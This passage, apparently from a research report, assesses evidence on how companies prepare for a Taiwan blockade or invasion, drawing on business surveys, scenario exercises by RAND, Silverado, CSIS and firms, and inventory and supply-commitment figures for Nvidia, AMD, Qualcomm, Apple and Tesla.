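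A senior manager in Taipei should know whether the office has an evacuation plan and a way to pay its staff if the banks close, but may not know how many AI chips the parent company holds in Texas or whether its engineers have prepared a design for Samsung, because headquarters makes those decisions. If a large chip buyer did reply, its answer would count no more than that of a distributor with twenty employees. Companies in information and communications technology made up just 10% of respondents in the 2024 survey, or about 22 companies, and that category covers much more than chips.

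Of the technology companies that answered in 2026, 70% planned to increase their investment in Taiwan and the rest planned to maintain it. Adding to their exposure can make commercial sense during an AI boom, and a company can invest in Taiwan while preparing for a crisis there. But the answers don't suggest that these companies' contingency plans involve moving away.

About 30% of the international companies said their Taiwan head office reports directly to an office in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau. The chamber doesn't discuss the problem this would cause in a blockade, when managers in Taiwan would take instructions from people who live under the government imposing it and might not be free to help. A serious plan would transfer authority to someone else in advance.

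The best evidence on the chip industry from this period is the Fox Business story, for which Reuters interviewed 15 semiconductor executives after the August 2022 drills. Terry Tsao, president of SEMI Taiwan, the local arm of the chip industry association, said that everyone was talking about business continuity plans but only a small portion of companies had recently started to make them. He had heard that most of those companies were foreign. The remark is hearsay from one well-placed person and is now four years old. It seems to conflict with the chamber's 40%, but the two can both be right, because the chamber's members are mostly foreign companies and many already had plans for other emergencies that they could revise.

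An executive at a large foreign chip company said that customers had started asking about its continuity plans, and that the company had passed the same questions on to its Taiwanese suppliers. Until then, the executive said, nobody had really highlighted military action in such plans. These requests can spread planning quickly through a supply chain, since one large buyer can make dozens of suppliers put a plan in writing. They can also produce documents that exist mainly to satisfy the customer. A major Taiwanese technology company began writing daily geopolitical reports after the drills, and one of its executives said it did so to calm foreign clients, not because it feared a war.

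An executive at a foreign chipmaker with factories outside Taiwan said more companies had got in touch to discuss alternative sources of chips made with older technology, but the meetings hadn't led to new business. The executive said no other manufacturer had enough capacity to replace TSMC for the most advanced chips. A senior executive at a Taiwanese chip company said foreign clients had put little pressure on the company because they understood "there's very little we can do".

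### British, German and Taiwanese companies

Other business groups in Taiwan have asked companies about tension with China, but less about their plans. The UK government's *British Businesses Survey Analysis Report* is based on a survey that 76 of nearly 200 British companies completed in November and December 2023. Of these, 62% said geopolitics had not changed their business operations, 18% reported moderate changes, and 3%, about two companies, reported significant ones. About 10% said tension and economic coercion between China and Taiwan had significantly disrupted their business.

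These results seem to show less preparation than the chamber's 35% from the same weeks, but the questions differed. A company can rewrite its continuity plan without changing how it operates. Many of the British companies also had little in Taiwan to protect. A quarter had no employees there, 30% had fewer than ten, and about 1% owned a factory.

The German Trade Office Taipei surveyed 251 companies between November 2023 and January 2024, and 39% replied. According to DIGITIMES (2024), 54.1% of respondents considered cross-strait relations a challenge, up from 45% in 2021. This figure measures worry, so it is at most the first level of evidence.

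CSIS's *Diversifying, Not Decoupling* comes closer to measuring action. It draws on a survey of more than 600 Taiwanese companies in November 2023 and an earlier one in July 2022. In the earlier survey, 13.0% of companies were already moving some of their business out of Taiwan, according to the copy of the study published by The Republic of Agora (2024). Moving a business costs money, so this reaches the fourth level. But "some" could mean a sales team or a whole factory, and the move helps a foreign chip buyer only if it includes production the buyer depends on.

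### More detailed answers from Japan

Japanese researchers have asked the most specific questions, partly because many Japanese companies have staff and suppliers on both sides of the strait. In November and December 2024, the news agency Kyodo surveyed 114 major companies, including Toyota and the airline group ANA. It found that 53% had taken concrete measures, such as drafting manuals, planning evacuations or stockpiling inventory (*Half of Japan firms prepared in event of Taiwan contingency*, Japan Today, 2025). Another 12% had no plans but saw a need to consider them.

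"Prepared" in the headline is a generous description of the 53%, which could include companies that had only drafted a manual as well as companies that had stockpiled goods. Unstable semiconductor supply was a top concern for 48% of the companies, but Kyodo's published results don't separate the measures, so it's unclear how many companies had done anything about chips.

The consulting firm KPMG does separate them. For *経済安全保障・地政学リスクサーベイ2026* (2026), a survey on economic security and geopolitical risk conducted with Thomson Reuters, KPMG wrote to the planning and risk departments of about 5,000 Japanese companies in January and February 2026. Only 209 companies gave usable replies, and 58.2% of those named tension over Taiwan among the risks that particularly concerned them. KPMG also asked what they had done with Taiwan in mind.

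| Measure taken because of tension over Taiwan | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | 32.9% | 28.8% |
| Identifying supply-chain risks | 15.5% | 19.7% |
| Writing a continuity plan for an emergency | 19.4% | 18.8% |
| Planning the evacuation of expatriate staff | 17.4% | 13.5% |
| Switching to other suppliers or adding new ones | 5.8% | 11.5% |
| Adding inventory | 1.9% | 4.3% |

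Fewer companies have taken the more expensive measures. About three times as many companies were worried about Taiwan as had written a plan for it, and only about nine companies had added inventory. The expensive measures did become more common, though. The share of companies that had changed or added suppliers doubled in a year, while the share with a continuity plan hardly changed. These changes are also uncertain, because there were only around 200 replies a year, and only 155 companies answered the question in 2025.

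Much of the gap between KPMG's 18.8% and Kyodo's 53% comes from the size of the companies. More than half of KPMG's respondents had annual sales below ¥100 billion. Among the 46 with sales of at least ¥500 billion, 20 (43.5%) had written a continuity plan with Taiwan in mind, with a margin of error of about 14 points either way. Kyodo also counted evacuation plans and stockpiles. If American companies follow the same pattern, the largest chip buyers are more likely to have a written plan than the average member of a chamber of commerce.

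KPMG sells advice on the risks its survey measures, so evidence that companies are behind helps it find clients. AmCham Taiwan would rather show that its members are coping. Each published the result that suits it. But the low response rate to KPMG's survey probably makes companies look better prepared than they are, since those that have done nothing about geopolitics have little reason to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

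The Institute of Geoeconomics' *Survey Results of 100 Japanese Companies on Economic Security 2025* (2026) is unusual in that it names the participants, though it doesn't give their individual answers. The Tokyo think tank got replies from 77 companies and institutions between November 2025 and January 2026, including NEC, Fujitsu, SoftBank, the chipmaking equipment maker Tokyo Electron and the consulting firm PwC Japan. Of the 67 that operate in China, 85.1% said that responding to a possible Taiwan contingency was an important topic for their business there. About 54.5% of all 77 called preparing for a Taiwan contingency, or for territorial disputes in the South China Sea, one of their biggest challenges in economic security. A company with no plan might choose that answer, but so might one that has worked on a plan for two years and found it difficult.

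General surveys of continuity planning give much higher figures, but these are not good evidence of preparation for a Taiwan crisis. Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) found that 75.8% of large companies had a business continuity plan. In KPMG's *レジリエンスサーベイ2026* (2026), a survey on resilience, the share was 92.9%, the highest since KPMG began asking in 2008. But no more than 30% had based their plans on risks such as geopolitics, human rights or climate change. Japanese companies have long planned for earthquakes, and those plans typically assume that suppliers elsewhere can still deliver. If Taiwan were cut off, a chip buyer could lose its main supplier even if its own buildings were undamaged.

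In its survey on geopolitical risk, KPMG also asked how companies were securing their supply of semiconductors and critical minerals, without mentioning Taiwan. In response, 22.7% said they managed inventory strategically, for instance by stockpiling parts they couldn't replace, and 16.4% had arranged emergency suppliers or transport. Both shares are well above the 4.3% that had added inventory because of Taiwan. Some of these companies may have built up their stocks after the pandemic chip shortage, or because China restricted mineral exports, and the parts would be just as useful in a blockade. Researchers who ask only about Taiwan will miss some of this protection. But a company that built its stock for another reason may never have worked out how long it would last without supplies from Taiwan, or which products should get the remaining chips.

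## Scenario exercises in which companies have taken part

A company can use a scenario exercise to find out how long it would last without supplies from Taiwan. Organisers describe an invented crisis in stages, and participants decide what to do at each stage before they learn what happens next. An exercise reaches the third level of evidence only if a company is testing its own plan. Executives also attend exercises as guests of governments and think tanks, which mostly want to learn about policy.

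Usable public records exist for five exercises or series of exercises involving companies. *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* (Martin, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise on the loss of Taiwan's chips that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, held with officials and industry representatives. Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington think tank, ran another for the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party and summarised it in *Silverado Conducts Tabletop Exercise on Potential China-Taiwan Conflict* (2023). CSIS presented a series of crises to investors and multinationals and reported the results in *Scared Strait*. The other two were companies' own rehearsals. The British telecoms group BT ran one, according to City A.M.'s *BT runs supply chain ‘war game’ signalling growing fears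 of China-Taiwan conflict*, and a British hedge fund ran the other, according to Business Insider's *Hedge fund turned to a wargame to plan for a Chinese invasion* (2024).

| Organiser | Date | Participants from business | Scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Completed by August 2022 | People from industries that rely on chips, none named | A quarantine in 2025, after which Taiwan either gives in or refuses |
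| BT, with the consultancy Prism | 2022, after Pelosi's August visit | BT's procurement staff in Dublin | China sinks a ship near Taiwan |
| Silverado, for the House committee | 11 September 2023 | Senior executives from finance and other industries, none named | Chinese forces mass near Taiwan in 2028 |
| CSIS | Over about a year, before Taiwan's January 2024 election | Hedge funds, banks, pension funds and multinationals, none named | Several, from an accidental collision to an invasion |
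| Knightsbridge Strategic Group, for the hedge fund | Reported in September 2024 | The fund's own officials; the fund is not named | China invades on 2 May 2025 |

### Who took part in New York

Silverado held the New York exercise under the Chatham House Rule, which bars participants from revealing who else attended. Press reports before the event were slightly more specific than Silverado's summary. The Financial Times listed investment banks, current and former pharmaceutical executives and retired senior officers as expected participants, according to the Taipei Times (2023). The New York Times listed Wall Street firms and retired generals, according to Business Insider. None of these descriptions mentions a technology company, although "other industries" could cover one.

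Mike Gallagher, the Republican who then chaired the committee, said the executives were so worried about Chinese retaliation that they seemed to be in a witness protection programme. They came in through a back door, according to *The House Panel Giving Washington A Reality-Check On China*, an article by Wu and Fu in The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. If that is accurate, the lack of names is weak evidence of who was in the room.

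The participants discussed how the United States and its allies could use trade and finance to deter an invasion, and how China would retaliate. They then returned to 2023 to consider what to change in advance. Silverado concluded that economic pressure would come too late if Washington waited for fighting to start. It also found the United States had strong leverage over chips but depended heavily on China for critical minerals. An executive might have left with a better idea of which sanctions to expect, but Silverado's summary doesn't mention any test of a company's own supplies.

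The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party had played a separate war game in April 2023, for lawmakers only. In the committee's *Gallagher, Krishnamoorthi lead committee members in wargame on CCP invasion of Taiwan*, Gallagher recalled that one of the heads of a leading financial company had put the chance of an invasion at "near zero". Chip executives had expressed similar doubts at their first classified briefing in 2021.

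### RAND's exercise, step by step

RAND's exercise is the best documented of the five and the only one mainly about chips. The organisers split the participants into three physically separate teams, representing the executive branch, Congress and industry. At each decision point, each team received suggested options, which it could ignore. It then agreed on a course of action and explained it to the other teams. RAND's staff spoke for China, Taiwan and the rest of the world, and judged whether the decisions would have worked.

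The crisis begins in 2025, when China demands unification and starts inspecting all air and sea cargo entering or leaving Taiwan. Most goods still get through, but China forbids Taiwan to export high-end chips to the United States. The teams played two versions of what happens next.

In the first version, Taiwan debates for a year and then agrees to unify. China takes control of TSMC's fabs without interrupting production, and skilled workers begin to leave the island. The government teams wanted strong and immediate action, including steps to protect American intellectual property. The industry team wanted to keep doing business with the fabs. It opposed making emigration to the United States easier for Taiwanese workers because it preferred a stable workforce in Taiwan, and it saw its own government as the main risk to business.

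In this case, TSMC is still producing chips, but Washington might stop American companies from buying them. A contingency plan that starts when chips stop arriving would not cover this. A company could have thought of this possibility by itself, but it could easily have dismissed it before a group of officials chose restrictions in the exercise.

In the second version, Taiwan refuses to unify but also declines to fight, and it asks the United States not to intervene. It stops exporting high-end chips to anyone, hoping to appease China without singling out the Americans. The industry team had few options because Taiwan gave no warning of the ban. A plan to fly finished chips out at the first sign of trouble could fail in this scenario even with the airports open, because Taiwan has banned the exports.

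China responds by cutting off nearly all of Taiwan's fuel imports. Basic services continue, but large factories shut down, and Taiwan stops making chips, both old and new types. The industry team now wants the government to decide who gets the chips that American fabs can still make. Martin and colleagues write that the United States has not seen government interference on that scale since the Second World War.

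That request is probably the most useful result for a large chip buyer. The buyer may have planned which of its products or customers would get the last chips, and may be counting on wafers from Arizona. But if the government allocates American production, the military or hospitals could come first, and the buyer could apply its own priorities only to what it was given. It can't learn from its own plan how officials and competitors would behave when they all want the same wafers.

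Some government players suggested stockpiling chips. RAND considered this unrealistic because companies design advanced chips for specific products, so there is no general type to store. This is a good objection to a national reserve, but a weaker one for a cloud provider, which knows which servers it runs and could keep spares.

The design of RAND's exercise partly guaranteed its conclusion that the players had only bad choices, because the organisers ruled out military action, scripted China's moves and gave allied countries no team. In the second version, all three teams, including industry, were surprised by how much the world depends on Taiwan. Their surprise is better evidence because nobody scripted it. RAND finished this work the same year the chip companies' trade group hired McKinsey to study the same danger, although RAND's industry players may have come from companies that only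 buy chips.

### Rehearsals by investors and by BT

The hedge fund's officials played themselves in the exercise. When China invaded, they sold what they could around the South China Sea, moved into US government bonds and dollars, and pulled out of technology companies because they expected chip shortages to hurt the shares. In the second phase, the European Union joined the United States, Japan, South Korea and Australia in imposing sanctions on China. The players had assumed that Europe traded too much with China to impose sanctions, and now agreed they would have to sell everything they held in China. A month into the war, they chose to invest heavily in chips made outside the region.

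The assumption about Europe could have gone unquestioned in a written plan for years. Finley Grimble, whose consultancy Knightsbridge ran the game, told Business Insider that thinking about consequences is easy "in your own head, or in a regular meeting", while a war game allows people to examine them. Grimble sells war games, but the players' mistake supports this claim.

Participants in the CSIS exercises indicated that markets would fall almost immediately if a Chinese and a Taiwanese fighter jet collided by accident, even if diplomats were likely to settle the matter. Damage to the real economy would take longer and would probably become as severe only if there were a blockade or combat. A company that had planned only for a chip shortage might therefore find it harder to raise money well before its chip inventory ran out, just when it needed to pay for other supplies.

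CSIS also found that governments and companies were guessing at each other's actions. RAND's teams had the same problem, which a company can't solve by running exercises on its own.

BT is the only company publicly named as having run its own Taiwan exercise. Its procurement staff spent two days working out how to protect the group's supplies after a military clash, according to the opening of a Financial Times story reposted as Risk Academy's *BT holds China-Taiwan war game to stress test supply chains*. BT said in a statement that, "like many businesses", it regularly simulated various scenarios. That reaches the third level of evidence. But BT has not published what its staff decided, so outsiders can't tell whether it changed any orders. BT is also not one of the large buyers of AI chips.

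Consultants describe wider demand. Prism, the American consultancy that helped BT, had run such exercises for an increasing number of corporate clients, according to another copy of the Financial Times story on Today in the Markets. In the Financial Times' *Executives Seek Briefings On Taiwan War Risk* (2022), the Washington advisory firm Beacon Global Strategies said that clients had asked about Taiwan only occasionally a year earlier, but that it was now being asked to brief chief executives directly. Requests for briefings don't show that companies ran exercises, however, and these firms benefit if demand for their services looks widespread. In a sponsored article from August 2025, *Scenario Planning for a Potential US-China Conflict* (George, 2025), the law firm Freshfields was still trying to persuade boards to hold Taiwan exercises.

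### Exercises in Taiwan in 2025 and 2026

AmCham Taiwan's resilience programme could in principle involve the big technology companies in an exercise. According to a brochure from AmCham Taiwan (2026), the chamber's board includes managers from Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Taiwan and Google Taiwan, and Google's Anita Chen is its chair. Andrea Wu, who heads the chamber's Strategic Resilience Council, said in Taiwan Business TOPICS's *Taiwan, Then, Now, and Next* (2026) that it was helping members prepare for worst-case scenarios through "institutionalized exercises", but gave no dates, participants or results. Wu's statement is a claim about a programme, which is the second level of evidence at most. A seat on the board doesn't show that a company has taken part in an exercise.

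The chamber's advice on drills is mainly about keeping people safe. Taiwan Business TOPICS's *Preparedness as the Foundation of Resilience* (2025) encouraged companies to hold drills based on the government's new civil defence handbook, which tells citizens how to find shelters, store emergency supplies and recognise disinformation. Such drills would make an office safer, but they wouldn't test its parent company's chip supply.

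Taiwan's government has been running much larger exercises. In early July 2026, it held a two-day drill in Nantou, a mountainous county in central Taiwan, that simulated a blockade, an earthquake, a bank run and finally an invasion. Reuters observed the drill, and according to its report, *Inside Taiwan's nightmare scenario* (AsiaOne, 2026), the participants were more than 370 government and military officials. Organisers said they had made the tests more realistic for infrastructure operators, some of which may be companies, but there is no confirmation that any technology company took part. An earlier exercise in the series, held in Tainan, was meant to test cooperation between government and the private sector, according to Taiwan's Office of the President.

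CommonWealth Magazine's *Taiwan Should Test Its Resilience Plans Until They Break* (2026) describes a drill in Kaohsiung that showed the risk of relying on a written procedure. Tom Wilson watched officials and volunteers at a school spend 40 minutes trying to get food rationing to work, going back to a document on a desk after each step. A neighbourhood chief told him that not everyone had a copy, and that they might not have one in a war either. Companies could have the same trouble if their instructions are on a server in another country. In August, Taipei and other parts of northern Taiwan simulated a degraded internet for the first time, according to Focus Taiwan's *Medical capacity reduction, internet slowdowns conclude civil resilience drills* (2026).

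Think tanks have also held exercises about the economy, usually with experts standing in for companies. These experts can predict how companies would react, such as panic among chip buyers, but can't reveal how many chips a buyer has. The Taiwan Center for Security Studies invited specialists in technology, energy and other fields to a three-day exercise in March 2025 (Chen and Liu, 2025, *2025 Regional Security TTX*). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, simulated a siege of Taiwan's energy supplies and described the exercise in a November memo (FDD, 2025). Domino Theory's *War Game Tests Taiwan's Resilience* describes a 2026 exercise in Taipei in which think-tank staff and other experts tested how markets, foreign workers and industries would react to Chinese pressure in 2030.

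### Chip designers, cloud providers and AI labs

No named chip designer, cloud provider or AI lab is known to have run its own Taiwan exercise. General searches of news reports, think-tank studies, congressional releases, Taiwanese government accounts and chamber publications found no such exercise by these companies or by a bank or insurer. The searches did not check each company's own publications individually, so they could have missed a brief mention in a speech or sustainability report.

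This silence is weak evidence that the exercises haven't happened. The public knows about BT's only because two people talked to a newspaper months later, and Prism's other clients and Knightsbridge's hedge fund remain anonymous. If one corporate exercise in ten became public and ten large technology companies had each held one, there would still be a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of hearing about none of them. Nobody knows the real rate, but the number of unnamed clients suggests that it is low.

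Exercises are also much easier to hide than a second manufacturer. A company can rehearse a blockade in a meeting room with a dozen employees and a consultant bound by a confidentiality agreement, at a cost too small to show up in its accounts.

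## Chip designers: Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm

The chief executives of Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm all heard the CIA's warning in July 2023. None of these companies owns a fab that could make its advanced chips, and all three have told investors for years that conflict over Taiwan could interrupt their supply. Those disclosures are only the first level of evidence that a company is preparing. A large stock of chips would also show up in its accounts, though it can keep a rehearsal secret.

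Such warnings can be very general. The one in Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results* mentions "global economic and political conditions" and the company's reliance on others to manufacture, assemble, package and test its products, but not Taiwan. It refers readers to the annual and quarterly reports for more detail. The document's figures are more informative.

### How long Nvidia's inventory would last

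To estimate roughly how many days a company's inventory would last, divide it by the quarterly cost of revenue, which is what the company spent on the products it sold, and multiply by 90. For the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin of 74.8%, so its cost of revenue was about $29.2 billion. Its inventory was $39.7 billion, according to Insider's *NVIDIA reported $115.8 billion in revenue for the third quarter of 2027* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the company's filings. That is about 122 days of inventory.

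39.7 ÷ 29.2 × 90 ≈ 122 days

Companies record inventory at cost, and Nvidia sells its products for about four times what they cost. Dividing its inventory by revenue would therefore give a misleadingly low figure of 31 days.

The same calculation for earlier quarters suggests that Nvidia has not been stockpiling, although its inventory doubled in a year and four months looks like a useful reserve, in line with the "several months" in McKinsey's study. The figures for those quarters come from Nvidia's commentary and a copy of an older edition on Boardroom Alpha.

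| Quarter ending | Inventory | Cost of revenue | Days of inventory |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $15.0 billion | $12.9 billion | 105 |
| October 2025 | $19.8 billion | $15.2 billion | 118 |
| April 2026 | $25.8 billion | $20.5 billion | 113 |
| July 2026 | $31.6 billion | $24.1 billion | 118 |
| October 2026 | $39.7 billion | $29.2 billion | 122 |

Between October 2025 and October 2026, Nvidia's inventory grew by $19.9 billion, but its days of inventory rose by only about five. Nvidia was selling nearly twice as much, so it needed nearly twice as much stock to cover the same number of days. The company attributes the recent increases to the launch of Vera Rubin, its newest generation of AI hardware.

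### Why 122 days is too high

Raw materials and unfinished products made up 78% of Nvidia's inventory in July 2026, up from 42% a year earlier, according to *Nvidia's inventory build shifts upstream as memory costs bite* (Hsiao, 2026). The remaining 22% was finished goods worth about $7.0 billion, or 26 days of sales, down from about $8.7 billion, or 61 days, a year earlier. If the mix was the same in October 2026 as in July, Nvidia had about 27 days of finished goods in October.

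So by the measure that matters most in a sudden cut-off, Nvidia's protection fell by more than half while its total inventory doubled. This probably reflects the upcoming Rubin launch rather than a decision about Taiwan, since a company buys parts before it launches a product. The share of finished goods may recover once Rubin is in full production. But a buffer that depends on the product cycle could be at its smallest when a crisis begins.

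The unfinished stock would help only if Nvidia could finish it. Hsiao reads the change in mix as a sign that Nvidia was buying scarce memory well ahead of the Rubin launch. An AI chip needs both memory and a processor, so whichever runs out first limits how many chips a company can complete. If Nvidia had enough memory for 150 days but enough processors for only 20, it could make 20 days' worth of chips. Memory has also become more expensive, so some of the increase in the inventory's value comes from higher prices rather than more parts.

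Nvidia doesn't publish how much of its inventory is in Taiwan. Some of the unfinished stock must be, because TSMC does most of the fabrication and packaging there. Those chips could still reach customers in a quarantine that let exports through. In a blockade, they would be stuck in Taiwan but remain on Nvidia's books. Any finished servers still on the island would be stuck too.

Sales growth shortens the estimate further. *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion in the current quarter. At the same gross margin, October's inventory would cover 109 days of those sales, and the finished goods alone would cover about 24.

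Rationing, by contrast, would make Nvidia's inventory last longer. If the company halved its shipments, 27 days of finished products would last 54, and it could send them to the customers who needed them most, but the total number of chips would stay the same.

### What a larger reserve would cost

At October's costs, another 90 days of finished products would tie up about $29 billion. Nvidia could afford that reserve, since it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders through dividends and share repurchases in that quarter.

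While TSMC's production lines are full, Nvidia can build a reserve of chips only by withholding ones that customers want now. Stored chips also lose value as newer ones replace them. According to a summary of Nvidia's October 2025 quarterly report in the Game Industry Library, the company recorded $3.6 billion in inventory provisions in the first nine months of that fiscal year, up from $876 million in the same period a year earlier. These provisions are accounting charges for stock that Nvidia may not be able to sell at full value.

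Much of that increase came from a single US government decision. In early 2025 the government began to require an export licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China, and Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase obligations it no longer needed. A loss like that gives a finance department reason to be wary of large stocks. A Taiwan reserve would carry less of this risk because Nvidia could hold chips it sells in many countries, but those chips would still become outdated.

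A cheaper option is to store unpackaged processor dies outside Taiwan, because Nvidia has spent less on them at that stage. This would protect the company only if someone outside Taiwan could package them.

### The $390 billion of supply commitments

Nvidia's commitments to buy parts and manufacturing capacity have grown far faster than its inventory. They rose from $50.3 billion in October 2025 to $119 billion in April 2026, $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. In *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, Shilov (2026) puts Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

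These very large purchase commitments give Nvidia priority when other buyers want the same parts and the factory is running. They don't help if the factory has no power or its exports can't leave, and the supplier's contract may well excuse it for failing to deliver in those cases.

Nvidia says the increases in July and October were mainly for memory, most of which comes from South Korea. If only Taiwan were blockaded, the Korean plants might keep delivering, and Nvidia could have to pay for memory with no processors to attach it to, much as it was left with purchase obligations for the H20. Its contracts, which aren't public, would determine whether it could delay or cancel the orders.

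The timing of the payments could make that expensive. As of July, $92 billion of the $279 billion in supply commitments was due by the end of the fiscal year in January 2027, and nearly all of the rest within the following two years. Including investments, leases and other items, Nvidia had promised to pay about $120 billion by January. It had $56.6 billion in cash and marketable debt securities, and customers owed it another $63.1 billion. Without new sales, those two amounts would add up to roughly what it had promised to pay.

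Nvidia probably wouldn't have to pay all of it in a Taiwan crisis, because suppliers on the island couldn't deliver. It could also stop repurchasing shares and borrow. But some customers might pay late, and a fall in the markets could make borrowing harder.

The memory contracts show that Nvidia can act quickly to secure a part it expects to be short of. In November 2026 it also announced agreements with Kinsus of Taiwan and Samsung Electro-Mechanics of South Korea for more capacity in substrates, the small boards that connect a packaged chip to the rest of a server. This fits Stratechery's view that companies respond more to shortages than to the risk of war.

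### What Arizona can and cannot replace

The best evidence that Nvidia is preparing is its agreement to buy chips from TSMC's plants in Arizona. In October 2025 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, visited the first plant to mark the completion of Nvidia's first American-made AI chip and called it a "historic moment". Mickle points out that Huang didn't mention that the chip would next go to a packaging factory in Taiwan, as the plant's output still did in December 2026.

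Nvidia's dies made in Arizona still depend on packaging in Taiwan, so they would add to the stock at risk as soon as they reached the island. If a blockade began, Nvidia would have to stop sending them and store them in the United States until TSMC or Amkor could package them there, possibly as late as 2029.

TSMC's Arizona production is also a generation behind Nvidia's products. The first plant uses a 4-nanometre process, which suits Blackwell, but Nvidia is beginning to replace Blackwell with Rubin, whose main processors use a 3-nanometre process. Rubin brought in about $20 billion in its first quarter on sale, almost a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. The second Arizona plant, which TSMC is starting to equip, is meant for 3-nanometre chips.

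Nvidia could go back to selling Blackwell in an emergency. Many customers would take an older AI chip rather than none, so the 4-nanometre plant would still be valuable once packaging was available. But Nvidia would have to share the plant's limited output with Apple and TSMC's other American customers.

In early 2025, TSMC promised the Trump administration four additional Arizona factories by 2028, two years ahead of its earlier plans, and it later agreed to buy land for at least five more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wants 40% of Taiwan's semiconductor manufacturing to move to the United States. But until TSMC opens large packaging plants there, each new fab will mostly increase the number of dies that cross the Pacific for packaging and then return.

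TSMC has given customers little reason to count on its Taiwanese plants if Taiwan is invaded. Mark Liu, then its chairman, told CNN in 2022 that nobody could take control of TSMC by force, because its fabs wouldn't work without constant contact with suppliers of materials, spare parts and software in Europe, Japan and the United States. Liu was arguing that an invasion would be pointless, so he had a reason to stress how fragile the fabs were. But his argument is plausible, and customers who accept it have to plan for production elsewhere.

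### Huang's answer on losing TSMC

At a Goldman Sachs conference in September 2024, Huang said Nvidia had enough of its own technology to move production from TSMC to another foundry if it had to, though its chips might perform worse or cost more.

In 2020 Samsung made Nvidia's main gaming chips while TSMC made its leading AI chip, so Nvidia's engineers have already worked with another foundry's process. Nvidia's investment in Intel also came with an agreement that the two companies would work together on AI chips, according to Mickle.

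Huang didn't mention that such a move usually takes years. Nvidia could replace TSMC quickly only if it had already done much of the work. He didn't name a second manufacturer or a chip ready to be made there, or say how much capacity was available. TSMC's other customers would also be seeking capacity at Samsung and Intel at the same time. His remark is second-level evidence at most, and it describes an ability more than a plan.

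Huang resigned in November 2026. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer who signed off on the memory commitments and reported the inventory figures, is now interim chief executive while the board looks for a permanent successor. That successor may not share Huang's confidence about leaving TSMC.

Nvidia's spending in Arizona reaches the fourth level, even if tariffs were the main reason for it. At best, Nvidia has a few weeks of finished products, a growing supply of US-made dies and enough money to pay for emergency redesigns. Nvidia doesn't reach the fifth level, because it can't yet package its leading AI chips in volume without Taiwan.

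### AMD and Qualcomm

AMD sells AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, along with processors for servers and personal computers. It relies on TSMC to make its most advanced products, so a blockade of Taiwan would hurt it in much the same way as it would hurt Nvidia.

AMD's case for being prepared also depends on TSMC's plant in Arizona. In April 2025 the company announced that it had successfully tested its current server processors there. That July its chief executive, Lisa Su, said at an AI event in Washington that chips from Arizona would cost between 5% and 20% more than those from Taiwan, and that a more resilient supply chain was worth the extra cost. Su stated AMD's motive more clearly than Nvidia has stated its own, though she spoke while the administration was threatening tariffs on imported chips.

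Every AI server needs server processors, but they can't replace AI chips. Like Nvidia, AMD has spent money on American production (the fourth level) but still can't make its most advanced products without Taiwan. Because AMD's sales are much lower than Nvidia's, it might also find it harder to get emergency capacity from Samsung or Intel.

Unlike Nvidia and AMD, Qualcomm mainly sells chips for phones. It has used both Samsung and TSMC to make its best phone processors, so it has recent experience of moving between foundries. In 2022 it raised its commitment to buy chips from GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, to $7.4 billion through 2028, largely from a plant in New York. It did so during a global chip shortage, before the CIA briefing and the current tariffs.

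GlobalFoundries doesn't make the most advanced chips, but its New York plant can supply older types that phones need, such as those that handle radio signals. A phone also needs a main processor, and Qualcomm still depends heavily on TSMC for its newest ones. Qualcomm reaches the fourth level too, and there is better evidence for it than for its rivals of a working relationship with other foundries. It might keep some of its older products on sale through a long blockade, if their packaging and testing didn't also depend on Taiwan.

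## Device makers: Apple and Tesla

Apple and Tesla design chips for their own products. If Taiwan stopped exporting, they would lose sales of phones, computers and cars that cost many times as much as the chips inside them. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, heard the CIA's warning in 2023. Mickle doesn't list Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, among those present, but Tesla's purchase is the only one that Mickle's sources attribute to fear of an attack on Taiwan.

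Apple and Tesla both plan to get more chips from American plants, but their plans are at very different stages. An order obliges the buyer to pay for chips, while a pledge to invest may cover much else. Neither helps in a crisis until a factory can deliver the chips.

| Arrangement | Announcement | Orders | Chips delivered by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple and TSMC, Arizona | Apple pledged another $100 billion of US investment, partly to support chipmakers | Commitments that, with those of Nvidia and others, justified three plants | Some, but they still go to Taiwan for packaging |
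| Apple and Intel | President Trump announced a deal | None confirmed | None known |
| Tesla and Samsung, Texas | Samsung announced a contract in July 2025 | The contract itself | None confirmed |
| Tesla and SpaceX, Terafab | The companies are investing $16.8 billion in their own chip plant | Not needed, since they would make the chips themselves | None |

### What Apple tells investors

Apple's *2025 Form 10-K* says in its risk factors that outside partners do "a significant majority" of the company's manufacturing. It lists Taiwan as one of six main locations, along with mainland China, India, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam. It warns that supply chains can be highly concentrated and that an escalation of tensions or conflict could cause significant disruption. Apple relies on one supplier or a few for many critical components, which would make any interruption worse, and it says its insurance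 may not cover all the losses.

These passages mention Taiwan only as a place where Apple's partners work and as a target of US tariffs. They don't mention TSMC or a blockade. Losing Taiwan would be more serious for Apple than losing Vietnam, because Apple could move a product's assembly to another country much more easily than it could replace the processor. An investor who knew nothing else about Apple might not realize this from the passages.

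In another filing, apparently an older one, Apple says partners in the same six places do "substantially all" of its manufacturing, according to the excerpt on Quiver Quantitative's *Risk Factors Dashboard*. The 2025 version has the weaker "significant majority" and adds that Apple also buys from partners in the United States. This fits with some production moving to America, but the sentence covers everything from chips to final assembly, so it is poor evidence of where Apple's processors are made.

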